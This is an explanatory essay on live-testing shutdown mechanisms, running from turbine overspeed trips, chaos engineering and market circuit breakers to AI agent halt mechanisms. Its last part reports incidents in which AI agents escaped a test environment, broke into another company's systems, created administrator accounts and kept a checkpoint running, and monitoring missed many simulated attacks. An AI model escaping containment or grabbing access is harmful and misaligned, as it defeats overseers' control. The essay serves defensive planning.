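Operators ran this test on Unit 4 at about ten in the evening on 9 February 2011. A briefing to a South African parliamentary committee, published by People's Assembly, gives the sequence:

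1. The turbine sped up, but the mechanical trip didn't act.
2. The electronic governor, which normally controls the turbine's speed, failed to hold it below the safe limit.
3. A modification to the controls let the turbine accelerate so fast that, once it passed 3,500 rpm, the operators had only seconds to reach the emergency buttons.
4. At about 4,100 rpm the turbine broke apart.

The force pulling a spinning rotor apart grows with the square of its speed. It is 21% higher at 3,300 rpm than at the normal 3,000 rpm, and 87% higher at 4,100 rpm. The turbine threw out blades, shaft couplings and bearing supports, and a fire broke out, but nobody was hurt. *Steam Turbine Failure During Overspeed Test* (2011), a presentation from the industrial firefighters' organisation JOIFF, includes photographs of damage to the roof, 20 metres above the turbine deck.

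The investigators included consultants for Eskom and for its insurers. According to Eskom (2011), they agreed that the root cause was a change the station had made to the governor in 2004, and that the direct cause was an operator who didn't follow the test procedure. They also criticised the station's management of people, plant and procedures. These findings explain why the backup was lost better than they explain the original failure, since Eskom's summary gives no reason why the mechanical trip didn't work. The governor's defect may well have gone undetected in earlier tests because a working bolt had ended them before the governor's limit was needed.

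Eskom never gave a figure for the damage in announcing these results. Its spokesperson told Fin24 only that the insurance claim was considerably less than the R3 billion mentioned earlier. The lost output is easier to estimate. In People's Assembly's *National Assembly Question 1310*, the energy minister put it at 575 megawatts, or about 4,000 gigawatt-hours a year. Eskom expected the unit back in mid-2012, so the planned outage of nearly a year and a half would have cost roughly 6,000 gigawatt-hours. At Eskom's average selling price at the time, that much electricity was worth about R3.3 billion. (Eskom's actual loss depended on how much of it other power stations replaced, and at what cost.)

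### Real and simulated overspeed

Where the protection measures speed electronically, a technician can test it without speeding up the turbine. A common type of sensor produces a pulse each time a tooth on a shaft-mounted wheel passes. With 60 teeth, 3,000 rpm produces 3,000 pulses a second. The technician disconnects the sensor, feeds in 3,300 pulses a second from a signal generator, and checks that the logic sends a trip signal. If the turbine is stationary, the test can also include closing the steam valves.

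Testing with a false signal doesn't show whether the sensor reads the shaft correctly, whether the valves close as quickly against flowing steam as they do when the turbine is cold, or whether they seal. Steam already inside the turbine also keeps driving it after the valves close, and the test doesn't measure how much further the speed would rise.

Technicians can check some of this at normal speed. If someone had fitted a wheel with 50 teeth and left the logic set for 60, the simulated test would pass but the real trip would come at 3,960 rpm. The display would also read 2,500 rpm while the grid was holding the turbine at 3,000. Technicians can also temporarily lower the trip limit to, say, 2,900 rpm and let the real rotation trip the machine. If they forget to restore the limit, they will find out at the next start, when the turbine trips before it reaches normal speed.

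A mechanical bolt is harder to test this way because it responds to the rotation itself. Some turbines can use oil to push the bolt out at normal speed. This shows that the bolt moves, but it is less direct evidence of the speed at which it would act.

Whether the real test is worth its danger depends on what else can stop the turbine. Suppose the trip mechanism fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, a real overspeed occurs once in twenty years, and the turbine is lost if the mechanism has failed by then. Over twenty years, the average rates of loss are:

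| Yearly test | Turbines lost per year | Equivalent to one in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0041 | 240 years |
| Real overspeed, nothing else to stop the turbine | 0.0089 | 110 years |
| Simulated signal that reveals 70% of failures | 0.0014 | 690 years |
| Real overspeed, with a separate stop that fails 1 time in 100 | 0.0003 | 3,300 years |

The real test is worse than no test if nothing else can stop the turbine, because it destroys a turbine every time it finds a failed mechanism. Without tests, a failed mechanism does damage only if a real overspeed follows. The real test is the best of the four when there is a dependable separate stop. The table leaves out the strain that each overspeed puts on the rotor, which is a reason to do the real test less often and simulate in between.

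### Conditions for a full test

The protection that stays active during a test must not depend on any part the test might find broken. An overspeed bolt, a governor and an emergency button may all rely on the same steam valves, and if those stick, none of the three can stop the turbine. Before an overspeed test, operators can press the emergency button at normal speed and confirm that the valves close and the turbine slows. This lets them find a fault before they put the machine in danger.

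The operators also need limits for abandoning the test, set before it starts. If a turbine must never exceed a speed n_max, is accelerating at a rate a, and takes t seconds to stop accelerating once someone decides to stop it, the decision has to come by

n_stop = n_max − a × t

Suppose the maximum speed is 3,600 rpm, the trip is set at 3,300 rpm, and a manual stop takes effect after five seconds. If the speed rises by 10 rpm every second, the operator can wait until 3,550 rpm, which leaves plenty of time to see whether the trip acts. At 100 rpm per second, the operator would have to stop at 3,100 rpm, before the speed reaches the trip setting. The test is possible only below 60 rpm per second, so the procedure must limit acceleration as well as speed. An automatic stop would shorten the delay and allow a wider margin.

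The Chernobyl operators should have ended the test when the reactor failed to reach 700 megawatts. The IAEA report recommends that when a procedure does not work as planned, staff stop and evaluate any change through a process prepared in advance. But the operators would have had to stop before withdrawing nearly all the control rods, because ending the test after that meant reinserting them, which was itself dangerous.

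Before a full test, engineers have to show that the shutdown leads to a safe state from every condition the test might reach, and that the process stays safe on the way there. For example, closing the steam valve makes a heated vessel safe only if the chemicals inside aren't already producing enough heat to keep the reaction going. Engineers can start with calculations, then test from mild conditions and compare the results with their predictions before moving to harsher conditions. If the results differ, they should find out why before going further.

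## Live shutdown tests in computing and financial markets

A chemical reactor may have only one shutdown valve, so a full test stops the plant. A large website runs on thousands of servers, so its operators can switch some off during a working day without most users noticing. Stock exchanges can't halt trading for just a few customers, but they can rehearse a halt on weekends, when they are closed. Website operators and exchanges can therefore practise shutdowns far more often than a chemical plant can, though some tests have caused outages.

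### Experiments on a running service

Netflix divides its video service among many small programs, each on its own group of servers. If a less important program fails, the others should use a fallback. For example, if the program that records where a viewer stopped watching is down, the film should start from the beginning. The fallback rarely runs, so it can stay broken for months without anyone noticing, like a jammed shutdown valve.

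Netflix's first answer was Chaos Monkey, a program that picks servers at random during working hours and shuts them down. Engineers soon learned to design every program to survive the loss of a server. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned this into a general method for causing failures in a live system to find out whether it copes:

1. Choose a measure of normal behaviour that reflects what users experience. Netflix counts how many viewers successfully start a video each second, a number that follows much the same curve every day.
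2. Predict that the failure won't change this measure.
3. Pick a small random group of users to experience the failure, and a control group who won't.
4. Cause the failure, compare the two groups, and stop early if something looks wrong.

Netflix later automated the procedure. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the program that remembers where viewers stopped watching. About 180 servers normally handle the requests that depend on it. The platform starts two small copies of this group, with two servers each, and sends 1% of users to each copy. Requests from one set of users carry a tag that makes every call to the program fail. The other set, the control, also gets new servers, so any difference between the two sets should come from the failure rather than the move.

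Netflix's ordinary monitoring data are typically five minutes old, too old to stop a harmful experiment quickly. The platform therefore counts successful and failed video starts separately and updates the totals every second. If the test group is doing much worse, the platform automatically stops the experiment. Experiments run only from nine to five on weekdays, when engineers are at work, and together they may affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.

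A hypothetical example shows why the small group matters. Suppose viewers try to start 2,000 videos a second and 1% of attempts normally fail. A group with 1% of the users makes 20 attempts a second. If the experiment makes another 10% of attempts fail, after ten seconds the test group will have about 22 failures and the control group about 2. That difference is enough to stop the experiment, which will have caused about 20 failed starts instead of the 2,000 it would have caused if everyone had been exposed.

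Smaller effects take longer to detect. If failures rise from 1% to 1.5%, the groups will have about 12 and 18 failures after a minute, a difference that could easily be chance. After an hour they will have about 720 and 1,080, a difference too large to be chance. Netflix therefore uses a crude check to stop experiments and a more careful statistical analysis afterwards.

An experiment on 1% of users can also miss a failure that appears only at full scale. Suppose a cache answers 90% of requests, and a database answers the rest and takes over when the cache fails. A cache failure for 1% of users raises the load on the database by 9%, but a failure for everyone makes the load ten times as high. The database could pass the small test every day and still be overloaded in a real failure, much as a valve can move easily through the first part of its travel and stall near the end.

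It is hard to tell how many companies experiment on live services. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing about chaos engineering, found that fewer sources covered experiments in production than covered defining normal behaviour or forming a hypothesis. That may mean many companies experiment only in test environments, but a count of publications is indirect evidence of what companies do.

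### Evacuating a region

Netflix runs the programs for everything except video streaming in three Amazon data-centre regions. If one region fails, engineers redirect its users to the others. They rehearse this about once a month, according to Basiri and colleagues, and expect the number of video starts to stay almost the same.

Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so engineers redirect users as though the region had failed. This is a real test of the redirection and the other regions' capacity. If three regions normally share the load equally, each of the other two has to carry 50% more. But moving users out of a healthy region is easier than moving them out of a failing one, where servers may respond slowly or return wrong results. Engineers can also send users back if the test goes badly, which they couldn't do in a real failure.

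The experiment platform doesn't run during an evacuation, because the evacuation has already used up the spare capacity that would absorb a mistake. The same reasoning applies to checking what else is out of service before approving a bypass.

### Google's disaster recovery tests

Google's engineers started the DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) programme in 2006 because, as O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* explains, an emergency is much easier to analyse when it isn't a real one. Once a year, over several days, they shut down live systems and keep key people from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider account in Communications of the ACM, describes what they found.

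In one exercise, Google's testers simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data centre. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations. A real earthquake would probably have cut off the offices too, so the testers disconnected the campus, and those services failed. The loss of the data centre also disrupted the login systems and locked most teams out of their computers. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the emergency alerts, but the system for redirecting the alerts was also down.

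Other problems involved people and paperwork. The approvals system for internal business kept working, but everyone who could approve anything or change the list of approvers was in Mountain View. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed diesel for its generators. Staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

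Google also had a written plan for emergency communications. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. On another call, somebody put the whole conference on hold, and everyone heard the hold music. The first exercise could not have revealed the 40-caller limit because only one person joined the call. A single full test is therefore weak evidence that a shutdown plan works, especially if the test stopped at an early step.

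DiRT has caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. To limit the damage, engineers from several areas review each test, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. Staff in a command centre watch all the tests in progress and step in when one goes wrong. Engineers can try a new test in an isolated copy of the system first, but the copy's settings may differ from those of the live system.

If a Google team already knows that its service would fail a test, it can ask for an exemption, but Google then counts the service as having failed. This seems a good rule for industrial plants too, where a postponed test can leave an old calculation on file as though nothing had changed.

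Google supplements its annual exercise with smaller tests, because recovery from the loss of a data centre can stall if a single basic service, such as the one that looks up network addresses, fails to switch to its backup. It advises continuously testing each service's switch to its backup and using the annual exercise for combinations that the smaller tests can't cover.

### Facebook, 4 October 2021

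A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres. On 4 October 2021, a command meant to measure its spare capacity disconnected the entire network. Richard (2022), an engineer at the company, said in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

Facebook (2021) explained the next day that staff had issued the command during routine maintenance. An audit tool was supposed to block commands that could do this much damage, but a bug let this one through. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add, so outsiders don't know how old the bug was or how Facebook had tested the tool.

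The bug in the audit tool was a dangerous undetected failure. One way to look for such a bug is to block the tool's connection to the routers, give it a list of harmful commands, and check that it rejects every one. Technicians use the same method to test a logic solver without closing the valve.

An automatic protection then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran the servers that translate its domain names into network addresses. If a site lost contact with the data centres, its servers stopped advertising themselves to the rest of the internet. This helps when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But with the backbone gone, every site lost contact and its servers stopped advertising themselves, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

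A test that disconnected one site would probably have passed, since the other sites would have served its users. The danger came from a common cause that triggered the same protection at every site. A designer could limit how many sites may withdraw at once, or keep the last few visible even if they appear unhealthy.

Engineers couldn't repair the network remotely because both the normal connection and the separate emergency connection were down. Many of their diagnostic tools also needed the address servers. The engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The routers were also designed to be hard to modify, even with physical access.

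Restarting was itself risky because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded anything from the electrical equipment to the caches. Facebook had practised restarting in its "storm" drills, in which engineers take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline and then bring it back. In the actual restart, the engineers restored the load gradually, and Facebook reported no further systemwide failures. But no drill had simulated losing the backbone, which would also leave the engineers without their tools.

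Anyone planning a live shutdown test should check that they can reverse it without relying on the system they are about to stop. Facebook had an emergency connection and a set of repair tools, but neither was usable when its backbone network went down.

### Cancelling a trading firm's orders

Algorithmic trading firms use programs that decide the timing, price and size of orders. A faulty program can send a flood of bad orders before anyone understands what is happening. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* therefore requires these firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one source without stopping everything.

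Several articles of the regulation deal with testing:

| Article | What the firm must do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 7 | Test, away from live trading, that an algorithm keeps working in stressed markets and that the firm can switch it off where necessary | Before deployment or a substantial update |
| 9 | Assess and validate its trading systems, continuity arrangements and overall compliance | Every year |
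| 10 | Test that its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy order flow or market stress | Every year |
| 14 | Review and test its continuity arrangements, including the policy for using the kill function and arrangements for shutting down an algorithm | Every year |
| 16 | Test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours | Periodically |

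The Article 10 test must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume that the firm reached in the previous six months. This requirement is useful because a firm is most likely to need the kill function when its systems are already overloaded.

But Article 10 also requires that the tests not affect live trading, and no article explicitly requires a firm to cancel live orders as a test. A firm could pass every year in its test environment even if an expired login would prevent it from cancelling orders on the real exchange. The firm could reduce this risk by using the kill function at the end of a trading day to cancel orders it no longer wants, just as a plant can use its shutdown system for a planned stop.

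Cancelling orders can leave a firm in an unsafe state. Suppose a firm owns shares and has an unfilled order to sell futures, which would protect it if prices fell. The kill function cancels that order but leaves the firm owning the shares. Article 14 therefore requires other arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and requires that a firm be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

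The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) noted that supervisors in different EU countries had applied the rules in different ways, including those on testing. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after any change to its "kill switch logic", and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. It also says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

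### Halting the US stock market

US exchanges halt all share trading if prices fall far enough in one day. They adopted these market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history of the trip limits. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, with advisers from investment and trading firms.

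The first limits were set at a fixed number of points, so they became more sensitive as the index rose. A fall of 250 points was 12% of the index in 1988. The exchanges raised the first limit to 350 points in January 1997. That was about 5.4% of the index at the time, but only 4.5% by 27 October, when the market fell through both limits and closed early after a drop of 7.2%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the limits had been much too low, so the early close was close to a spurious trip.

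In 1998 the exchanges changed the limits to percentages and set the first at 10%. In May 2010 the index dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes, without triggering a halt. Since 2012 the limits have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the broader S&P 500 index. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

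The circuit breakers had been idle for more than 22 years when the pandemic reached the markets in March 2020. The 7% limit then tripped four times in ten days:

| Date | Halt began | Time since the market opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | About 4 minutes |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | About 6 minutes |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 1 second |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Nearly 3½ hours |

A central data processor checks the index every second and sends out a message to trigger a halt when the index passes a limit. The exchange where each share is listed then sends a separate halt message for that share. The working group found that all of the more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time in March 2020.

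Connected markets were slower to halt. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. CME, the main exchange for stock index futures, didn't subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt message, so its staff listened to a conference call and halted trading by hand, about a minute late each time. About 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

The working group also found that the index calculation was a single point of failure. S&P calculates the index in three data centres, which protects against the loss of one, but there was no fully independent backup. An error common to all three could have prevented a halt or caused a false one. S&P said it would arrange for a separate organisation to calculate the index as well.

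The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But its members ran the mechanism or traded under it, and four halts in such an unusual month are limited evidence. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, broadly supports this conclusion. It found that the halts helped to stabilise the market, particularly by encouraging people to buy the shares that had fallen most. It also found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and that exchanges differed significantly in when they reopened.

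Before 2020, the data processors were already running four circuit breaker tests a year, and each exchange had to join at least two. Most trading firms could choose whether to take part, but the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had required some of its members to join one test a year since 2018.

In 2019 the exchanges prepared their first test of how they would reopen on the day after a 20% fall. While preparing it, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening, and that the processor for many of the shares would have rejected official closing prices during a halt that lasted until the end of the day. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure and tested it successfully in September 2020.

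After the March halts, the MWCB Working Group recommended that every exchange require its designated member firms to take part in at least one test a year. Each firm would have to confirm that it could receive the halt and restart messages and send orders afterwards, or that it had tried to. That wording is rather weak, because a firm that tried and failed could still confirm this. NYSE's permanent rule, as the SEC described it in 2022, requires the exchange itself to take part in every industry-wide test. Members that take part must report any inability to process the messages, and the exchange must keep the records. The exchanges must also analyse any real halt and report to the SEC.

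### What makes live tests tolerable

Netflix can limit the harm from an experiment because its servers are largely interchangeable. It can make a program fail for only 1% of users, and some AI services can do the same. This doesn't work for parts that everyone shares. Facebook had one backbone, and Google's login systems served nearly all of its teams.

Quick reversal matters just as much. In the invented example, the experiment caused only 20 failed video starts because it affected few people and ended after ten seconds. If everyone lost the service for six hours, about 43 million attempts would fail. A plant that trips during a test can't return to normal in ten seconds, and the restart may be more dangerous than the shutdown.

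Exchanges have neither advantage during a market-wide halt, but they have closing times. Regular US share trading takes up 32.5 of the 168 hours in a week. The tests of the reopening procedure in June 2019 and September 2020 both took place on Saturdays, when a mistake couldn't interrupt regular trading and staff had until Monday to fix it. Saturday tests are less realistic, because nobody is trying to sell in a panic. Netflix has no closing time, so it experiments during working hours, with real users on the service and engineers ready to respond.

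## Which parts of an AI halt mechanism can be tested live

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that works through a task in many steps. A company that runs agents usually runs thousands of nearly identical ones, so it can test the halt mechanism by stopping a few during a working day, much as Netflix does with its servers. It can also cut off a small share of users or clear its agents out of one region. A complete stop is much harder to rehearse, and the company can't test the mechanism on copies it doesn't know about.

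### Layers and the people who control them

Feldgoise and colleagues list several levels at which somebody could stop an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues also point out that the organisation able to act at a given level may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, arrange similar actions as a ladder and name who would have to carry out each one. Put together, the layers look roughly like this:

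| Layer | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application and account access | Developer, cloud provider or the business using the agent | Revoke one agent's credentials | Close the service to all customers |
| Model serving | Developer, or a firm running the model under licence | Stop one running copy | Stop every copy of a model |
| Network | Data centre operator, internet carriers and exchanges | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site |
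| Chips | Data centre operator or cloud provider | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip on a site |
| Data centre power | Data centre operator, utility, grid operator, government | Switch off one rack | Cut the site's grid supply |

The right layer for halting an AI depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the developer can close the account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broad actions by different organisations.

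Companies have begun to sell tools for the access layer. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft has a product, Agent Kill Switch, that cuts agents off from the resources they need.

Halt mechanisms built into chips are mostly proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that data centres could install. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes a suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none came.

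This also uses the de-energise-to-trip principle, so it is prone to the same spurious trips. Suppose one message in 10,000 gets lost at random. A chip that stops at the first missed message would have a 13% chance of stopping needlessly on any given day. If it waits for three missed messages in a row, random losses will almost never stop it, but a real halt takes about three minutes. A fault at the sender would still stop every chip. Operators could test the arrangement live by withholding messages from one chip at a time, which would reveal any chip that would keep running during a real halt because its timer had failed.

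### One halt from detection to confirmation

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, 2,000 in each of five regions, and together they take 1,000 actions a second. Users submit 90 jobs a minute, and the agents can finish 100. A halt would go through five stages:

1. **Detection.** A monitoring program reads the agents' actions and flags some of them as dangerous.
2. **Decision.** An engineer receives the alert and decides whether to stop the agents, and how many.
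3. **Command.** A central controller sends the stop order to the five regions.
4. **Execution.** Each region blocks new launches, stops the running agents and revokes their credentials. The order matters. If a region stops the agents first, the scheduler that keeps them running may treat them as crashed and start replacements.
5. **Confirmation.** Somebody counts what is still running, using evidence that doesn't come from the controller, such as network traffic or the power the chips draw.

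The agents keep working during the first three stages. If detection and decision take an hour, the agents take 3.6 million actions before the command goes out. If execution then takes a minute, they take at most 60,000 more. Making execution twice as fast would hardly change the total, so a useful drill has to include the people who receive the alert.

A halt mechanism also can't be more reliable than the detection that triggers it. Axios reports that when the monitoring Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was tested against 40 simulated attacks, 20 escaped it in all ten trials and only eight triggered it every time. The other 12 triggered it in only some trials, so a single test of one of them could have given either result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more vulnerabilities.

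In a chemical plant, a safety function whose sensor missed half of all demands would not qualify even for SIL 1, however good its valve was. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the testers specially designed these attacks, and nobody knows how closely real incidents would resemble them. But detection is one of the easier stages to test on a live service, because the company can feed simulated attacks into the monitor while blocking the stop command, just as a technician pumps up the pressure on an isolated sensor.

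### The US order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

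The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A halt mechanism can only be as narrow as the information used to pick its targets. To find gaps in this information without stopping anything, a company can try to list the accounts that a hypothetical order would cover.

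The software developer Willison (2026) recorded when Fable 5 stopped, using a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 pm and failed at 9:59, about four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Anthropic's statement didn't break down the delay, so outsiders can't tell how much of it went on legal advice and how much on the technical work.

The log is good evidence about one user's access, but it doesn't show when the last customer lost access, whether long jobs already in progress continued, or whether copies of the models kept running inside the company. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message directed Willison to an older one, Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

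The order amounted to an unplanned full-scale test of the access layer. The conditions were easy because the developer cooperated and knew where its models were running, and there is no sign in the public accounts that the models tried to avoid the halt.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment. They broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes two earlier chances to stop them.

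On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In the terms used for industrial plants, the sensor worked, but the people acting as the logic solver decided against a trip. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had knocked out an internal software service, responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July before staff fully understood what had gone wrong, as had happened with the restart at Salem. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.

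Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI (2026) credited them with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. They couldn't stop the agents, which were running at OpenAI, and they still didn't know whose model was responsible when they disclosed the incident on 16 July. Feldgoise and colleagues list "where is the incident originating from?" among the questions to answer before ordering a halt, and in this case the answer didn't come until 20 July.

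The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response. Its investigators found that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Anyone who plans to use AI to diagnose an emergency should check beforehand that it will perform the task. Facebook's engineers similarly needed repair tools that didn't depend on the broken network.

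OpenAI's own halt began with a separate alert on 19 July, about unusual activity on its internal systems:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete an administrator account that an agent had created | 12 hours 52 minutes |
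| 20 July | OpenAI has fully blocked new launches of the test | About a day |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of models has stopped | 4 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 6 days |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another version from the same family | 10 days |

At the pace of the invented example, agents would take 20 million actions in the five and a half hours before the first stop. During those hours, the real agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems. One of them created the administrator account in the table at 16:48, nearly five hours after the alert. Stopping that agent didn't remove the account, which existed for another eight hours. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, none of which would have shown up in a count of running processes.

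Confirming the shutdown took longest. Staff reported on 23 July that everything was off, but on 29 July they found a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from one stage of its training, that was still handling a little traffic. OpenAI also had to secure the model's weights, the stored numbers from which anyone with suitable hardware could start it again. It moved them to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

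OpenAI is developing a company-wide tool to find and halt tests by type of work, type of agent or task. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. Under these rules, the responders on 27 June should have paused the run, because the alert was genuine.

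OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but catching a known incident in a replay is easier than catching an unfamiliar one.

The plan also includes automated probes that regularly check whether security controls work. It doesn't include a rehearsal of a halt, and Anthropic didn't describe one in its June statement either. A published report of a drill would be more useful than either company's account of a real halt if it gave the time of each stage, the number of agents the company expected to stop, and the number still running according to an independent count.

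### A ladder of partial tests

The company with 10,000 agents can begin with a dry run. The controller sends the stop order to all five regions with the last step blocked, and each region returns a list of the agents it would have stopped. Engineers compare the lists with network traffic. Nobody loses service, and the dry run covers everything up to the moment of stopping. The next tests actually interrupt something:

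| Test | What to measure | What stays untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop one agent | Time to its last action, whether a replacement starts, what happens to its job | Agents missing from the company's list |
| Revoke credentials for 1% of agents | Time to the last accepted request, agents still acting, failed jobs | Credentials nobody recorded, 10,000 revocations at once |
| Throttle traffic to half for ten minutes | Highest rate that gets through, jobs waiting, delays to users | A complete stop |
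| Drain one region | Processes left behind, jobs that move elsewhere, delays in other regions | Losing all five regions, failure of the shared controller |
| Switch 1% of users to an earlier model | Share of jobs that still finish, errors, complaints | Capacity for everyone, faults that both models share |

**Stopping one agent** disrupts little work, so the company can test it often. Suppose a faulty update makes 1% of the agents ignore the order to stop. A single test on a random agent has a 99% chance of missing the fault, but 300 tests, which take a month at ten a day, have only a 5% chance of missing it. Engineers should take the time of the agent's last action from the tools it used, not from its own process, because an email it scheduled or a program it started on another machine may still go out or keep running after that process stops.

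**Revoking credentials** can take effect slowly. Some services accept a login token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. If tokens last an hour and the agents received theirs at random times, about half of the 100 agents in the test will still be able to act after 30 minutes. In a full halt that relied on revocation alone, the agents would take about 1.8 million actions before the last token expired. The small test reveals this delay, but not how the revocation system performs under the load of a full halt. A system that handles 50 revocations a second needs two seconds for 100 agents, but more than three minutes for 10,000.

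The test also requires each agent to have its own credentials. Many research workloads at OpenAI shared one credential for the internal software service, so revoking it would have cut off all of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

**Throttling** slows dangerous agents without stopping them, which may still be useful while somebody decides what to do. A live test of throttling harms users for longer than the test itself lasts. If the agents can finish only 50 jobs a minute for ten minutes while users submit 90, 400 extra jobs will be waiting at the end. At full speed the agents finish 100 jobs a minute, so the queue shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear.

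**Draining a region** leaves four regions that can together finish 80 jobs a minute. If users are submitting 90, the queue grows by 600 jobs an hour, so the company should run the test at a quieter time. It should also check whether the work stopped or moved to another region. Cloud services normally restart interrupted work elsewhere, which helps in a power failure but is dangerous in a halt. The drained region can have no running agents while the total across all five is still 10,000. If the company lets the agents finish their current jobs, the last will take up to 100 minutes, so a test of an emergency stop has to interrupt at least some of them.

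An empty region is also a good place to look for agents that aren't on the list. Nobody will notice three forgotten agents among 10,000, because they produce only about 0.03% of the traffic, but once the region is empty they produce all of it. The company could search the whole service by draining each region in turn, without ever halting everything, although it could miss an unlisted agent that moves between regions. A search like this might well have found OpenAI's last checkpoint sooner.

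**Switching users to an earlier model** makes a halt less costly, so companies are less reluctant to order one. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that competitive and operational costs discourage companies from using a kill switch even when it is trivial to build. In June, Willison's script received an error message containing the name of another model, but the script had no instruction to switch, so it stopped. A test on 1% of users would show how many customers' programs also stop.

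Passing that test doesn't mean everyone could switch. If the earlier model's servers can handle 3,000 agents, they will run 100 easily but fail under 10,000. The company could load the earlier model onto the servers it has just freed, but the small test doesn't measure how long that takes. The earlier model may also share the fault that prompted the halt. OpenAI, for example, stopped derivatives of its research model as well as the model itself.

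### Everything at once, and copies held elsewhere

All five regions could pass their separate tests and still fail together, because they receive commands from one controller and the engineers who operate it may all log in through one system. If the agents or a fault disables that login system, no region receives the halt command. The company can test for this by blocking the normal login during a dry run and asking the engineers to issue the command another way.

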